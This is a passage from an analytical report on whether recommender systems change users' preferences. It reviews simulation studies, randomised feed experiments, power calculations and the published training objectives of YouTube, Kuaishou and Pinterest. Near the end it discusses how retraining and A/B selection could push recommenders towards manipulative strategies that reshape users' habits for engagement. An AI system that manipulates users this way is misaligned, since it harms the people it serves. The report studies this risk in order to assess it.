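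No check of this kind can confirm the estimated preferences of real users, because nobody has the true values. Carroll and colleagues suggest trusting a model more if it predicts behaviour well. The most informative test would be to use the model to predict how people will behave under a recommender absent from its training data, and then run that recommender. But this test cannot decide between two models that predict behaviour equally well and disagree about preferences.

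### Simulated users based on psychology

Psychological research on how tastes change can help narrow down the possible models. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) proposes expressing a documented effect mathematically, working out what it predicts for a recommender's users and comparing the predictions with data. The paper applies this procedure to three effects.

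Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In an experiment with pictures of fictitious products, each showing raised the rating of a product's proportions by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to the unfamiliarity, the rise was only 0.03 points. Curmei and colleagues model the effect by moving preferences part of the way towards whatever the user sees, a rule that Lankireddy and colleagues also use.

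In hedonic adaptation, pleasure fades and people return to a baseline. In one study, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. Operant conditioning depends on surprise, so people turn towards content that is better than they expected and away from content that disappoints them.

The resulting models make different predictions. Under mere exposure, a user's ratings stay fairly constant even as the content changes. Under operant conditioning, ratings swing up and down because the user's expectations rise with each good recommendation until the content disappoints, interest collapses and the user moves on to something else. Under hedonic adaptation, preferences move towards a fixed point whatever the recommender does. A platform with good records could look for these patterns in them.

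Curmei and colleagues did not make that comparison and left estimating these effects from data to future work. They found no evidence in the psychological literature for the swings that their own model of conditioning predicts. The experiments they cite lasted from seconds to days, so those experiments provide little evidence about a feed that someone uses for years.

Curmei and colleagues' approach is still useful for criticising other simulations. They find it implausible that interest grows without limit in the model by Jiang and colleagues. They also object to a 2021 paper by Carroll and colleagues in which simulated users adopt whichever preferences they expect to be most convenient. This idea comes from an economic theory, and the paper does not discuss whether the theory applies to recommender systems. The 2022 paper bases its simulated users on the same theory, so the objection also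 weakens its evidence about how much recommenders change people. The objection matters less for the estimation method, which learns from data how preferences change and could learn a different rule.

One simulation shows that a recommender can steer users' preferences while their recorded behaviour looks healthy. The recommender showed only items in the direction in which a user's preferences had recently moved, to keep them moving. With users who respond to mere exposure, it achieved both higher engagement and more varied consumption than a standard recommender that balances the two. An assessor who checked only engagement and variety would have preferred the system that deliberately changed users' preferences.

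### How modelling choices change the findings

Simulations based on real data can still give different results depending on how researchers set them up and which outcomes they compare. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used Amazon purchase histories to simulate shoppers and recommenders that keep learning from them. They reported that the feedback loop makes individual shoppers' purchases more diverse. Four months later, in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), which also uses music-streaming data, much the same team reported that individual diversity fell over time with every recommender they tested.

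The apparent contradiction comes from comparing groups with each other in one case and following them over time in the other. Suppose that shoppers who rarely follow recommendations go from buying in 30 categories to buying in 20, while shoppers who often follow them go from 36 to 26. At the end, the shoppers who often follow recommendations buy more diversely, in 26 categories against 20, but both groups have lost 10 categories over time. Barlacchi and colleagues found this kind of pattern. How often people followed recommendations mainly affected the level of diversity, not its long-term direction.

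The decline is therefore also not clear evidence that recommenders cause harm. In the example with shoppers, both groups lose the same number of categories, so recommendations do not explain the loss. Part of the decline may come from the rule for what the simulated shoppers choose on their own. They choose from a set of 40% generally popular items, 40% items from their own purchase history and 20% items that are new to them. An item they once bought because of a recommendation can therefore return later as their own choice. This is a form of preference change, but it comes from the programmers' rule and not from evidence about shoppers.

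Barlacchi and colleagues call this rule a "structured null model", meaning a reference point more realistic than random choice. They also cite earlier work in which swapping one standard choice model for another significantly changed the predicted diversity. A finding about preferences is more credible if it holds under several such rules.

### Language models as users

Many recent simulators use large language models to play the users. The model receives a description of a person, their history and a list of recommendations, then picks one recommendation. Researchers don't have to write a formula for how people choose, but they still need to check the model's behaviour. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of the field, includes two separate requirements under a simulator's fidelity: matching real distributions of behaviour and matching how real people respond to a change.

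Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mirroring Users*, tested whether language models could pick the item a real user had chosen from a list of five, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The best models were right 34% to 35% of the time on news data, the only data in the test that included the lists people had actually seen. A small model scored no better than chance before training on 10,000 examples of user behaviour and matched the best models afterwards.

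On seven other datasets, covering books, films, games and other products, the best model averaged 55%. But Wei and colleagues had to build those lists by mixing the item a person had chosen with others selected partly at random. The task may therefore have been easier than choosing from a real feed, where a recommender has already removed most unsuitable items. The strongest commercial models in the comparison date from November 2025, and newer ones may do better.

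A higher score would still not validate these simulators as evidence about preference change. The test covers a single choice, which a model could predict well from a user's history without representing how a month of recommendations would affect that user. The test also leaves out people who choose nothing, even though losing interest is one way for preferences to change.

The benchmark in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compares the topics that people engage with on consecutive days over three months, scoring each pair of days from 0 (the same topics) to 1 (no overlap). Real users averaged 0.63. Synthetic users in an existing dataset averaged 0.17 and changed more abruptly when they did change. Someone who relied on these synthetic users to assess preference change could mistake the rigidity of the simulation for stability in real preferences. The score for real users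 does not measure their preferences, since the topics they engage with also depend on what the feed offers that day.

Researchers can make simulated users' preferences more changeable, but they must decide how the change works. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), a language model writes a psychological profile from a user's real history. The simulation combines this profile with a memory of recent choices and a summary of changes so far. How fast preferences shift depends partly on how much the memory holds and how much weight the original profile keeps. If the simulated users' preferences narrow, the design of the memory may be as much a cause as the recommender.

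Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *PsyBer-Agent* that existing users simulated with language models imitate short-term reactions but miss fatigue, mood and shifting preferences. Their simulator gives each user three hidden states that change over time, and they calibrate these against real interaction logs. This should make long simulations more realistic, but the logs do not record fatigue or mood, so the calibration has the same problem as any other attempt to infer a hidden state from clicks.

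Language models that simulate users can also link traits that a designer meant to keep separate. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines simulators in which one setting controls what users like and another controls how long they browse. Changing the browsing setting also changed the simulated preferences, and the error carried over into measures of satisfaction. In a test of preference stability, a platform that attracts more active users could then appear to have changed users' tastes.

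These checks mostly concern how closely simulated users resemble real ones. Whether simulated users respond to a new recommender as real people would is a causal question, so answering it requires an experiment on both. The Netflix researchers used their randomised experiment this way to check a statistical model of how recommendations affect viewing. A simulator of preference change would have to pass a harder test, predicting how the experimental groups differ after everyone has gone back to choosing from the same titles.

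## Experiments on live platforms: what they found and what they could not show

A randomised experiment removes the main difficulty with logs because chance decides who gets which feed. The groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the feed. Experiments with real users show that changing a feed can greatly alter what people see and how long they stay. The evidence that it changes their attitudes or tastes is more mixed, and most of it concerns political attitudes, not tastes in content.

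### A feed built from random profiles

The closest real counterpart to the random recommender in the simulations was an experiment in India, on a platform similar to TikTok with about 200 million users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) calls the platform TipTop to keep its name confidential. From February 2023 until the end of the year, TipTop switched off personalisation for about 2 million randomly chosen users and kept the usual feed for a control group of 6 million. Kalra analysed the 231,814 people across both groups who used TipTop in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. Users had accepted such experiments in the terms of service but did not know they were in one.

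TipTop's recommender uses matrix factorisation, which represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers. The platform replaced the treated users' lists with random numbers close to the average user's. Their feeds were then more like that of another fairly typical user than an even draw from the catalogue.

Kalra looked mainly at toxic posts, meaning those that a Google tool scored above a set threshold for rude or disrespectful language. Most of the toxic political posts attacked India's Muslim minority. These are the averages per user for the first month:

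| Outcome | Usual feed | Change with random profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 247 | −35 (−14%) |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | −5.0 (−27%) |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | −0.09 (−20%) |
| Toxic posts shared per toxic post viewed | 0.040 | +0.007 (+18%) |

Time on the platform fell by 35%, from nearly seven hours a month. The averages also combine users who saw fewer toxic posts with users who saw more. Among the fifth of users whose feeds had been most toxic, views of toxic posts fell by 49% and shares by 34%. The fifth with the least toxic feeds saw about 13 toxic posts instead of 10, but did not share more of them.

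Kalra concludes that people's behaviour depends mostly on the tastes they already have. A model fitted to the data suggests that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic content reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. This is some evidence against exposure changing preferences quickly. But in the model, preferences are fixed and the feed can influence users only through their ideas of what others find acceptable, so the model cannot show that preferences stayed the same.

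The rate of sharing may also have been higher because many people use TipTop to find posts to forward on WhatsApp. Someone who wants to forward a certain number of political posts will share a larger proportion when the feed offers fewer. The dose was also small for the users with the least toxic feeds. Under the rule in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, three extra showings would raise the chance of a click by less than one percentage point.

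Kalra also surveyed 8,387 users after the experiment. Political attitudes did not differ between the groups, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points. By then, the treated users had received the random feed for almost 11 months, which makes this an unusually long test of attitudes. But many of them had used TipTop less. Those whose feeds had been most toxic reported spending more time on other apps, though this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). If they found similar content there, their total exposure may have changed little.

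### When the recommender learns from an experiment

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports that a one-week campaign on a Chinese short-video platform changed people's feeds for at least two months, because the recommender learned from their responses to it. The platform wanted people to sleep more, so in spring 2022 it raised the scores of short clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a randomly chosen 10% of users and ended for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed. The analysis compares 100,000 treated users with 100,000 others.

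The treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app at night during the campaign and 2.18% more time overall, although only 18% of them received a clip. Eight weeks later, their night use was still 3.6% higher than the control group's. Over those eight weeks, gaming videos made up a 3.9% larger share of their recommendations than of the control group's, and videos about books a 2.4% smaller share. The margins of error for these shares were calculated as if each day of a user's activity were independent, so the smaller shifts are less certain than they appear. The effect on night use during the campaign is large enough that it would still be clear after correcting for this.

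In the eight weeks after the campaign, treated users watched 8.8% more gaming videos than the control group did. Most of this increase came from the recommender, which showed them 6.8% more of these videos. The number watched equals the number shown multiplied by the proportion that people watch, so this proportion rose by only about 1.9% (1.088 / 1.068 ≈ 1.019). Since the assignment was random, the campaign must have caused the increase in viewing, but the increase alone does not show that people's taste for gaming videos changed.

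Even the remaining 1.9% need not reflect a change of taste. The researchers think it more likely that the recommender became better at choosing gaming videos for each person. Recommendations shifted towards categories that fans of celebrity videos already received often, while the proportion watched rose in almost every category, related or not. The researchers could not fully rule out that the campaign made people more attached to the platform.

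The platform could have tested this by restoring the recommender's earlier profiles for half of the treated users. If their extra viewing then stopped, it came from what the recommender had learned about them. If it continued, something about the users had probably changed. Without such a step, even a perfectly randomised experiment cannot separate changes in the users from changes in the recommender's profiles of them.

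### Chronological feeds and political attitudes

Surveys avoid part of this problem because their questions do not depend on what is in the feed. The best-known feed experiments used them to measure political attitudes. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation over issues and affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing party compared with one's own.

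People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Yet Guess and colleagues found no detectable effect on either kind of polarisation or on other political attitudes. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* lists two similar results from the same collaboration with Meta. Reducing content from like-minded sources did not affect attitudes, and neither did reducing reshared posts.

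These null results deserve considerable weight because the researchers had predicted an effect in advance and the feeds did change. They are evidence that ranking a feed by algorithm instead of by date does not have a large effect on existing users' political views within a few months.

A later dispute concerns the feed that the control group received. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* reports on a letter that five social scientists published in *Science* in September 2024. They objected that the 2023 study did not account for a series of temporary emergency changes Meta made to Facebook's algorithm after the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. For part of the experiment, the chronological feed may have been compared with a version of the algorithm that spread less misinformation than usual. If so, the study could have understated how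 much misinformation the ordinary algorithm spreads. The letter shows that a platform can alter a baseline in the middle of an experiment, though it does not show that attitudes would have changed under the ordinary algorithm.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube, which let them control what each group was recommended. They filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments with about 2,500 people each, participants watched up to five videos and chose each new one from four recommendations. Two of the four took the same side as the last video in one group, and three did in the other. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

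The more slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos, and liberals chose 6 points more. Random choices would have produced a shift of about 12 points in each case. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions hardly moved, although the experiments could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

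The survey questions could detect persuasion. Liu and colleagues compared moderates who had started with a liberal video with moderates who had started with a conservative one, and some of the differences were two or three times the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect for the recommendations. In a fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed the same, and again they did not polarise substantially. Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people. They also varied only one recommendation in four, so a feed that showed a single side could have stronger effects.

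### Switching an algorithm on and switching it off

An experiment on X found that the effect of changing feeds depends on which feed people started with. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active US users in the summer of 2023 to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people in the final sample had been using the chronological feed before, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

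The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. Positive numbers mean a move in a conservative direction, except in the last row, where they mean stronger partisanship and polarisation.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policies and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
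| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only three effects in the table are statistically significant, the first three for switching the algorithm on. 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not produce the opposite change. Its estimated effect on all attitudes has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a full reversal.

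Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more conservative content than the chronological feed, and people who switched to it started following more conservative activists. After seven weeks, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. So some of the algorithm's influence would continue after someone switched it off. This may also be why removing the algorithm had no effect on attitudes in the Facebook and Instagram study.

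The evidence for this persistence is indirect. Gauthier and colleagues did not turn the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people, so they could not observe whether the new opinions lasted. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently from those who keep the default. The results held after adjustments for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but some relevant traits were not recorded.

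The experiment is good evidence that a deployed recommender influenced its users, but it doesn't settle whether X's users are stable. A shift to the right on inflation or Ukraine is not a change for the worse by any standard that all sides accept. Even if it were, it would count against stability only if X's recommender had no incentive to cause it, and comparing two feeds can't show whether the recommender had such an incentive.

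In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a change that more people would consider harmful. For ten days, a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers to raise or lower posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. People who saw more of these posts felt colder towards the opposing party, and people who saw fewer felt warmer. Rates of liking and reposting did not change significantly.

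This shows that affective polarisation can respond to a feed within days, though the null results for chronological feeds might have suggested otherwise. But the researchers selected the posts for their hostility, so in the terms of Farquhar and colleagues, they showed that the state is manipulable, not that it is unstable. The result for likes and reposts is more relevant, because if hostile posts bring no extra engagement, training a recommender on engagement does little to reward it for making people hostile. Any hostility it did cause would then be a side effect, and evidence against stability.

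### Small effects that add up

An experiment's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

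people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations therefore requires 2 × 7.84 / 0.0004 = 39,200 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

An effect of 0.02 standard deviations is tiny, but people use recommenders for years. If a recommender had this effect every month and none of it faded, the total after three years would be 36 × 0.02 = 0.72 standard deviations, six times the effect of switching on X's algorithm. If a tenth of the accumulated change wore off each month, the total would level off at about 0.20, and if half wore off each month, it would level off at 0.04. A one-month experiment can't distinguish between these cases, however many people take part.

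The next table gives the smallest effects that some of the experiments could reliably detect. The figures for Kalra's experiment come from the same formula, adapted to groups of unequal size. The figures for the X experiment come from the reported confidence intervals, which are narrower because Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for what they knew about participants beforehand. Group sizes alone would give higher figures, about 0.16 for switching on and 0.09 for switching off.

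| Experiment | Outcome | People compared | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra, platform records | Viewing and sharing | 63,041 and 168,773 | 0.013 |
| Kalra, survey | Attitudes | 4,236 and 4,151 | 0.06 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | Attitudes | Just under 600 per group | 0.12 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | Attitudes | Just under 1,800 per group | 0.06 |

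Only the platform records could reveal an effect of 0.02, but they measure behaviour that depends on the feed. In the surveys, users answer questions about themselves, but too few take part to detect an effect that small. If switching on X's algorithm had a true effect of 0.02, an experiment as precise as the one by Gauthier and colleagues would find a significant result about 7% of the time, hardly more often than if there were no effect.

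### From "no effect found" to "no important effect"

A nonsignificant result may mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Equivalence testing distinguishes between the two. Before the experiment, researchers set a margin, which is the largest effect they would consider unimportant. They conclude that the feeds are equivalent only if the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin of zero. An experiment that is too small can't show equivalence because its interval is too wide.

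For switching off X's algorithm, the 90% interval for the effect on all attitudes runs from about −0.02 to 0.05. That is narrow enough to show that the two feeds are equivalent within a margin of 0.10, but not within 0.02. Establishing equivalence within 0.02 would take about 42,800 people per group, even if the true effect were zero. Because stability concerns only changes for the worse, a one-sided test is enough, which would take about 30,900 per group.

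The margin should depend on how long people will use the recommender and how quickly its effects fade. A margin of 0.10 standard deviations might be reasonable for the total effect after three years. If the same margin applied to each month's effect, it would allow a total change of 3.6 standard deviations over the three years, assuming the effects didn't fade.

An average can hide large changes in a few people, so researchers can also count those who cross an important threshold, such as saying that political violence is justified. If 2% of users say this at the start, detecting a rise to 2.2% takes about 81,000 people per group. On a platform with 200 million users, that rise would mean 400,000 more people saying it.

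### What surveys of attitudes leave out

Most of these surveys asked about politics, while proposals to protect users' preferences usually concern what people want to see. Someone could come to want only one kind of video without changing their view of the minimum wage. Political attitudes may also be among the harder things to change. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the University of St.Gallen's summary of the X experiment, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than several weeks to change.

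General survey questions may miss changes that more specific ones would detect. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* describes an internal Facebook study with a larger sample, in which big changes to the algorithm had no effect on how meaningful people found their time there or on their well-being. The researchers concluded that they probably could not rely on such general surveys, and suggested asking people about specific experiences with content. In another study, people who took a month's break from Facebook reported different experiences but not different attitudes towards others. However, people's experiences can change without their preferences changing, so questions about experiences would complement a test of preferences, not replace it.

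Of the measures used in these experiments, Kalra's sharing rate comes closest to capturing content preferences, because it tracks how often people share the toxic posts they see. But the two groups saw different posts, so the rate still depends partly on the feed.

### Users who arrive already shaped

Nearly everyone in these experiments had already used the platform, often for years. If a recommender changes people's preferences mostly in their first few months, a later trial compares two groups it has already changed, and removing it has no effect unless the change wears off. The X experiment found different effects from switching the recommender on and switching it off, as one would expect if early changes last, although even the people for whom it was switched on were existing users of X.

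This also limits Kalra's conclusion that people's tastes are largely fixed. The users with the most toxic feeds may have already had a taste for such posts when they joined, or they may have acquired it from TipTop's recommender before December 2022. A taste acquired that way could be just as resistant to a month of random posts. Data on people who joined after the experiment began could have distinguished between these explanations, but Kalra's sample did not include any.

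### Spillover between groups

A randomised comparison assumes that treating one person does not affect anyone else. On a social platform, people in one group may forward posts to people in the other or argue with them. Kalra considers this a minor problem on TipTop, where few users follow one another and only 1% received the random feed.

Recommenders also link users in a less visible way, because they learn from everyone's behaviour together. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the treated users' responses became training data for a model that also served the control group. If the control group's feeds shifted in the same direction, the measured difference was smaller than the true effect. The researchers therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds, but they expect little spillover because only a tenth of all users were treated.

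In a test of stability, this error makes a recommender look safer than it is. If a quarter of an effect of 0.02 also reaches the control group, the measured difference is only 0.015, and detecting it takes about 69,700 people per group instead of 39,200.

Keeping the treatment group small limits spillover, but the trial then can't measure effects that depend on creators changing what they post. Kalra notes that creators had no reason to change their posts when only 1% of users got a different feed. If a platform changed everyone's feed, creators would adapt, and users would respond to the new content as well.

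### A trial that could support stability

To provide evidence of stability, a trial would need to test a narrow claim, such as the earlier one that ranking by predicted clicks will not raise support for political violence by more than one percentage point within a year. If 5% of users support political violence at the start, a one-sided test with 80% power needs about 5,900 people per group. If 40% drop out during the year, each group has to start with about 9,800. Lowering the limit to a tenth of a percentage point would require a hundred times as many people.

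The platform would assign people at random at sign-up, before their first recommendation. They would still bring habits from other services, but this recommender would not yet have changed their preferences. Because no baseline is neutral, some people would get a chronological feed and others a random one. Each group's recommender would learn only from that group's data. To limit contact between groups, the platform could assign whole communities instead of individuals, but the trial would then need more participants. It would need about twice as many if each community had 100 people whose answers were slightly alike (a correlation of 0.01).

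The researchers would ask the same questions every few months to see whether effects accumulate or fade. At the end, they would compare what people choose from the same set of items. They would then return all groups to the same recommender, erase its record of each person's earlier behaviour, and repeat the comparison some months later. They should also check that their questions can detect a change, as Liu and colleagues did by comparing opening videos. An outside party would need a log of every change to the algorithms to avoid a repeat of the dispute over Facebook's baseline.

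Lost advertising revenue would not necessarily make such a trial too expensive. Kalra estimated that switching off personalisation for all of TipTop's users would have cost about 4 million rupees, or roughly $48,000, in the first month. For 1% of users, the cost would be less than $500, although a platform in a richer country would lose more. Ethics may be a greater obstacle, because the trial exposes people to a possible harm to measure it. The researchers would need informed consent, which makes the sample less typical, and a rule for stopping early if one group gets worse.

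A favourable result would support the claim for that recommender, platform and year. It would be evidence of stability only if the recommender's objective did not reward changing users. If it did, the trial would show that the recommender had not caused this particular harm. That might be because some other behaviour was rewarded more, which an update could change.

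## Finding out what a deployed recommender is trained to do

To find out whether a recommender has an incentive to change its users, an assessor needs to establish four facts:

- the reward signal, meaning which user responses earn reward and how much each one counts
- the horizon
- how often engineers retrain the system on behaviour that its own recommendations influenced
- the metric that decides which version of the system the company keeps

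The reward and the horizon show whether the training objective gives credit for later engagement from users whose preferences have changed. Retraining and selection matter because they can favour long-term effects that the objective leaves out. Companies disclose some of this in engineering papers, but they write these papers mainly to show that a method improves their metrics, and often describe the gains more precisely than the reward.

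### YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that picks candidates from millions of videos for YouTube's home page and the panel beside each video. A separate model then ranks these candidates together with those from other models. The candidate-picking model is trained with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a recommendation more likely in future the more reward follows it.

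Chen and colleagues say only that the reward reflects different user activities and that a video gets no reward if the user doesn't click on it. They count rewards over a horizon of 4 to 10 hours. If a video gets someone interested in chess and they watch chess all evening, the video's reward includes that evening's viewing but not the chess they watch next week. The objective can therefore create an incentive to change preferences, but only in ways that increase the reward within hours.

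The model trains continuously on data less than a day old. Much of this data comes from other models and earlier versions, so the logs overrepresent whatever those systems recommended often. Off-policy correction compensates by multiplying each example's weight by π/β, where β is the probability that the old systems chose the video and π is the probability that the new policy would choose it. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, ten items earn rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy chooses the worst item ten times as often as the best. The new policy learns to choose the best item every time with the correction, but only 4.5% of the time without it.

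The correction does not undo earlier recommenders' influence on users. If last month's recommender made people keen on chess, today's model still learns from people with that interest. A complete correction would also adjust for the old and new policies leading people into different states, such as different interests, but Chen and colleagues leave this adjustment out to keep their estimates from varying too much.

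The gains in live tests were small. Viewing time rose by 0.07% when the training data included responses to partly random recommendations. Off-policy correction did not significantly change viewing time, though users watched 0.53% more videos. Adapting the correction to pages that show several videos at once raised viewing time by 0.85%. Chen and colleagues take the increase in videos watched as a sign that people enjoyed YouTube more, but a change in users' tastes could also have caused the increase.

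### Training for return visits at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has published an objective with a much longer horizon. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained a policy to make people come back sooner. Eight existing models predict how a user will respond to each video, for example by liking it or watching for a long time. The policy decides how much weight each prediction gets for that user, and the app shows the six videos with the highest totals. If T₁ is the time between the end of one visit and the start of the next, T₂ the gap after that, and so on, training minimises

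T₁ + 0.95T₂ + 0.9025T₃ + …

The fourteenth gap still counts about half as much as the first. Training also rewards watch time and interactions such as likes.

This objective creates an incentive to change users, because anything that brings people back sooner improves the score, including a new habit of checking the app. The policy has limited ability to create such habits, since it can only adjust eight weights and cannot single out a particular video. But if long viewing sessions make some people more attached to the app, it could learn to give predicted watch time more weight for them. An assessor could not rely on stability alone to protect these users.

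Cai and colleagues compared the policy with an older method of tuning the weights. The difference grew for about 100 days, until people in the test group opened the app 0.45% more often. Next-day retention, the share of users who return the following day, was 0.053% higher. The slow growth could mean that users were gradually changing, but it isn't clear evidence of that, because the policy was also still learning during the test. Kuaishou has since launched the system for everyone.

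### Generative recommenders

Since 2025, several companies have described generative recommenders, which produce the code that identifies a video piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's. During training, a reward model scores each video the recommender selects by combining the chances that the user will click, like, comment or watch for a long time. The objective looks myopic because each score concerns a single video.

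Without further filtering, OneRec showed many more clips from accounts that repackage viral videos. Kuaishou's engineers therefore lowered the reward for these clips whenever the clips' share exceeded a set limit, which reduced the clips' exposure by 9.59%. An assessor who knew only the main reward would miss such adjustments.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender trained on users' real reactions instead of predicted ones. For each video, the system compares how long the user watched with how long the same user has watched other videos of similar length. The top quarter of videos by this measure earn +1, videos the user marks as disliked earn −1, and the rest earn 0. This comparison weakens the incentive to make someone watch everything for longer, because the longer times would become that person's new standard and stop earning extra reward. But the engineers chose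 playing time because it correlates closely with time spent in the app and with LT7, a measure of retention over seven days, and neither of these adjusts for what was previously normal for the user.

The same report contains rare evidence on retraining. One version of the model learned only from reactions to the older system's recommendations, while another also learned from reactions to OneRec's own. Compared with the original OneRec, the first version raised time in the app by 0.165% but lowered the number of videos watched by 0.9%, while the second raised time by 0.227% and videos watched by 0.7%. Learning from behaviour it had influenced thus helped the system increase engagement, though perhaps only by correcting its mistakes. *AIGQ* (2026), which concerns search suggestions on the shopping platform Taobao, similarly reports that daily updates based on clicks raised the click rate in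 a ten-day test.

Other published objectives concern the next item. *PLUM* (2025) trains a generative model to predict the next video a YouTube user watches, using examples selected partly by engagement and satisfaction signals. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) describes a model that predicts which short videos a user is likely to engage with next. Both models only supply candidates for later ranking, so their objectives don't show what the whole platform optimises. X's published code covers ranking, but code alone doesn't show which test results led a company to keep it.

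### Why a myopic objective is not enough

A myopic model can be part of a system with long-term goals. For push notifications, the best myopic policy is always to send one, because a myopic policy ignores any later harm from annoying the user. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) explains that companies typically handle such problems by adding hand-written rules to myopic models. An assessor who examined only the model would miss the long-term goals that the rules serve.

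The way a platform chooses between versions of a recommender can also favor longer-term effects than its training does. Platforms usually test a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the current one. *PIT* (2026) reports that Kuaishou's primary measures are time in the app and LT7, a measure of retention. Suppose that two versions both learn only from the next click, but one happens to show more videos that get people into the habit of checking the app. The company would keep that version because it retains more users, even though training never rewarded it for forming habits.

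This is an inference from how platforms choose between versions, and the published tests do not show that it has happened. A version can benefit from changes it made earlier, as in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues studied. For example, *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a seven-day test on Kwai in Brazil that assigned users to groups by device. In such a test, a version keeps serving people it has already influenced. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) similarly suggests that retraining and tuning short-term systems might push them towards manipulative long-term strategies that raise profits.

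Companies can choose between versions of a recommender on the basis of very small effects. The *OneRec Technical Report* treats a gain of 0.01% in LT7 as significant, and *SWIM* (2026) reports a gain of 0.048% from a new way of choosing between lists of videos on Kuaishou. If 80% of users return within a week, a relative gain of 0.05% would raise this to 80.04%, a difference of 0.001 standard deviations. The attitude surveys in the feed experiments could reliably detect only effects of about 0.06 standard deviations or more. A company could therefore keep a version because of changes in its users that are too small for such surveys to detect reliably.

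The most direct evidence of selection for long-term effects comes from Pinterest. To choose rewards, Wang and colleagues studied people who had used the site on no more than one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days a week for the next two weeks. The researchers searched about 1,000 measures of behaviour for early signs of this shift and used the results to decide which rewards to try in A/B tests. The resulting rewards count actions within a session, but Pinterest chose those actions because they tend to come before a lasting change in behaviour. That change may not be a change in taste, and the rewarded actions may not cause it. For example, someone who starts saving pictures of kitchens may be renovating and would have come back anyway.

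YouTube has automated part of the selection. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes language-model agents that propose changes to the reinforcement-learning model that ranks videos on the watch page. The agents first screen their ideas offline, and A/B tests then compare the best ones on the company's main business metrics. On the YouTube-wide metric, the agents' changes outperformed, on average, 64% of those that engineers had launched by hand over six months. If agents can test more ideas than people, they strengthen the selection and any tendency it has to favour versions that change users.

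Other features of these tests weaken the selection. Many last only a week or a few weeks, which is too short to favour a version for habits that take months to form. A version can also raise retention by matching people's existing tastes better, which may be easier than changing them. And a version that retains more users during a test can do worse in the long run, because some kinds of users leave sooner than others (*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, 2024).

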